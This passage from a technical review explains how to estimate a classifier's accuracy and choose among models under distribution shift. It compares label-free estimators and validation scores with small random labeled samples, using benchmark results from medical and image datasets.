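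The defense of these estimators is that real shifts are usually less hostile than the counterexamples. Each one depends on a particular regularity:

| Estimator | What must hold on the target |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | The predicted probabilities are still calibrated |
| ATC | Wrong predictions above the threshold are as common as right ones below it |
| Agreement line | Accuracy follows the same line as agreement |
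| Reweighted source accuracy | p(y\|x) is unchanged and the inputs overlap |
| Distance between predicted and source class proportions | The true class proportions are unchanged |

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimators commonly assume p(y|x) stays the same, and that researchers have mostly studied these estimators under strong assumptions about the source of the shift.

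Baek and colleagues reply that their method at least comes with a check, which is whether the points fit a line. The check worked on their benchmarks, but it would fail for the hospital with the new labeling rule. Each pair of networks would agree equally often at both hospitals, so the points would fit a line almost perfectly, and the estimate would be 10 percentage points too high.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how often these regularities hold, using ten estimators, 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. They scored each estimator by the rank correlation between its ranking of the models and their ranking by true accuracy, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a reversed order. Nine of the ten estimators scored above 0.7 on corrupted CIFAR images, which earlier studies used heavily, but none did on iWildCam. ATC scored 0.96 on FMoW but 0.30 on tumor patches, where the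 agreement method scored −0.64 and so tended to rank worse models higher.

The estimators did worst where a spurious feature misled the models. Models trained on celebrity photos learned to link blond hair with women and then confidently classified blond men as not blond. On this group, the estimator based on class proportions scored −0.92. This near-total reversal is expected because the estimator assumes that class proportions match the source. Everyone in the group is blond, so more accurate models make predictions that are further from the source proportions.

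*ODP-Bench* used only 30 models for this dataset and 180 photos of blond men, so the figures are uncertain. Still, estimates based on a model's confidence seem least reliable when the model has learned the wrong feature, which is when an operator most needs a warning. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by using a separate foundation model. A second model may not make the same mistakes as the first, but it can't detect that a hospital has changed its definition of tumor.

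### Which labels to use for choosing a model

Researchers choose settings and stopping points in three main ways:

- **Source labels.** A developer always has these, but they can favor a model that relies on a spurious feature.
- **Labels from another domain.** Using these, as in the WILDS experiments, is legitimate for a developer who has them. It works best if the other domain differs from the source in the same way as the target does.
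- **Target labels.** These give the best results but break the rules of unsupervised adaptation.

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) found that most papers that choose among checkpoints (saved versions of a model) use target labels to do so. The practice has continued. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) chose its own models without target labels in one experiment, but the published scores it used for comparison were each method's best as measured with those labels.

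In *RLSbench*, Garg and colleagues compared stopping training at the point of highest target accuracy with stopping at the point of highest source accuracy. The choice changed results by about 2 points on images, 8 on tables and 2 on text, though the difference on text became negligible once they corrected for class proportions. Two points is as much as CORAL gained on average over source-only training on office objects. A paper that uses target labels to decide when to stop training could therefore report a gain of that size from a method that does nothing. These figures cover only the stopping point, so using target labels to tune every setting could inflate results further.

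### Scores that need no target labels

A developer can score each candidate model without target labels. Some scores are higher when the model's predictions are confident, and some of these also increase when the predictions are spread over the classes. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes deep embedded validation (DEV) as weighting each source example's loss by how much the example resembles the target data. Other scores are higher for models whose predictions agree with those of the other candidates.

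None of these scores is reliable across methods and datasets. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) compared models selected using several scores with the best models according to target labels. For DANN, the average loss in accuracy was 5.5 points with DEV and 11.5 with SND, a score based on how tightly target features cluster. For all 12 adaptation methods, choosing the model with the worst SND score gave better results than choosing the one with the best.

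In the most thorough recent test, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong and colleagues tried 13 scores on medical images. Even when they used the best score for each shift, which requires target labels to identify, the chosen model was on average 6.4 points less accurate than the best available one. On one shift between two types of eye image, the same score had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.88 for one adaptation method and −0.42 for another. Scores were even worse at comparing models from different methods. For example, source error ranked one method's models fairly well (0.57) but had almost no correlation with accuracy across the best-scoring models from every method (−0.04).

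Combining scores seems more promising than using one alone. In their study of MRI and X-ray shifts, Xiong and colleagues used each score to select one model per adaptation method, averaged the selected models' predictions, and chose the single model that agreed most with that average. This raised average accuracy to 84.5%, from 81.5% with the best individual score, and closed about a third of the gap to the accuracy achieved when target labels are used to choose the model.

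Agreement also did well on blood-cell images. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026), the model with the highest source accuracy had an F1 score 0.235 below the best model's, while selecting by either of two agreement scores gave a model only 0.051 below it. Selecting by a score that rewards even use of the classes gave the best model when the target classes were balanced, but failed consistently when they were not. The agreement scores were not tested on imbalanced classes. A weakness of agreement is that if most of the candidates rely on stain color, the one that agrees most with the others probably does too.

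### Labeling a small random sample

A random sample of labeled target inputs gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the type of shift. If a model is right on 80% of 200 such inputs, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 points, so its accuracy is probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. The average error of such an estimate is smaller, about 2.3 points, and that is the figure to compare with the errors of ATC and the agreement line. On natural ImageNet shifts, ATC's average error of 0.8 points was as good as about 1,600 labels at this accuracy. On Living-17 with new subgroups, its error of 11.4 points was no better than about eight labels. Without labels, an operator can't be sure which of these cases applies.

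The sample has to be random. Labeling only the inputs that are hard for the model to classify would make its accuracy look too low. The sample should also come from many slides, because patches from the same slide resemble one another. Rare classes need more labels. If 10% of patches contain tumor, a sample of 200 has only about 20 tumor patches, and a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points.

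Testing two models on the same sample measures their difference in accuracy more precisely than testing them on separate samples, because only the inputs on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose two tumor classifiers disagree on 20 of the 200 patches, and one is right on 14 of those and the other on 6. The difference in accuracy is 4 points, with a margin of about 4.3, so it could be due to chance. Separate samples of 200 would give a margin of nearly 8 points.

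Choosing among hundreds of models is harder, because some will do well on a small sample by luck. Xiong and colleagues tried this in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, labeling either 5 to 25 brain scans or 1% to 5% of the other target images:

| How the model was chosen | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Smallest labeled sample | 74.8 |
| Largest labeled sample | 79.5 |
| Best label-free score for each shift | 78.2 |
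| Averaging predictions from models that all the scores chose | 78.0 |
| All target labels | 84.5 |

Choosing a model with the smallest labeled sample worked less well than choosing with the label-free score, but an operator couldn't have known which score to use for each shift. The results for labeled samples are slightly inflated because the sampled images also counted toward the final accuracy. Averaging many models' predictions was nearly as good overall but failed badly on one X-ray shift, where it reached 55.1%, compared with 82.9% for the best single model.

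Labels cost money, especially for brain scans, and even 1% of a large X-ray collection can be more than 260 images. A developer can reduce the cost by using label-free scores to pick out a few models, then using labels to compare only those. The final accuracy estimate should come from labeled inputs that the developer did not use to choose the model.
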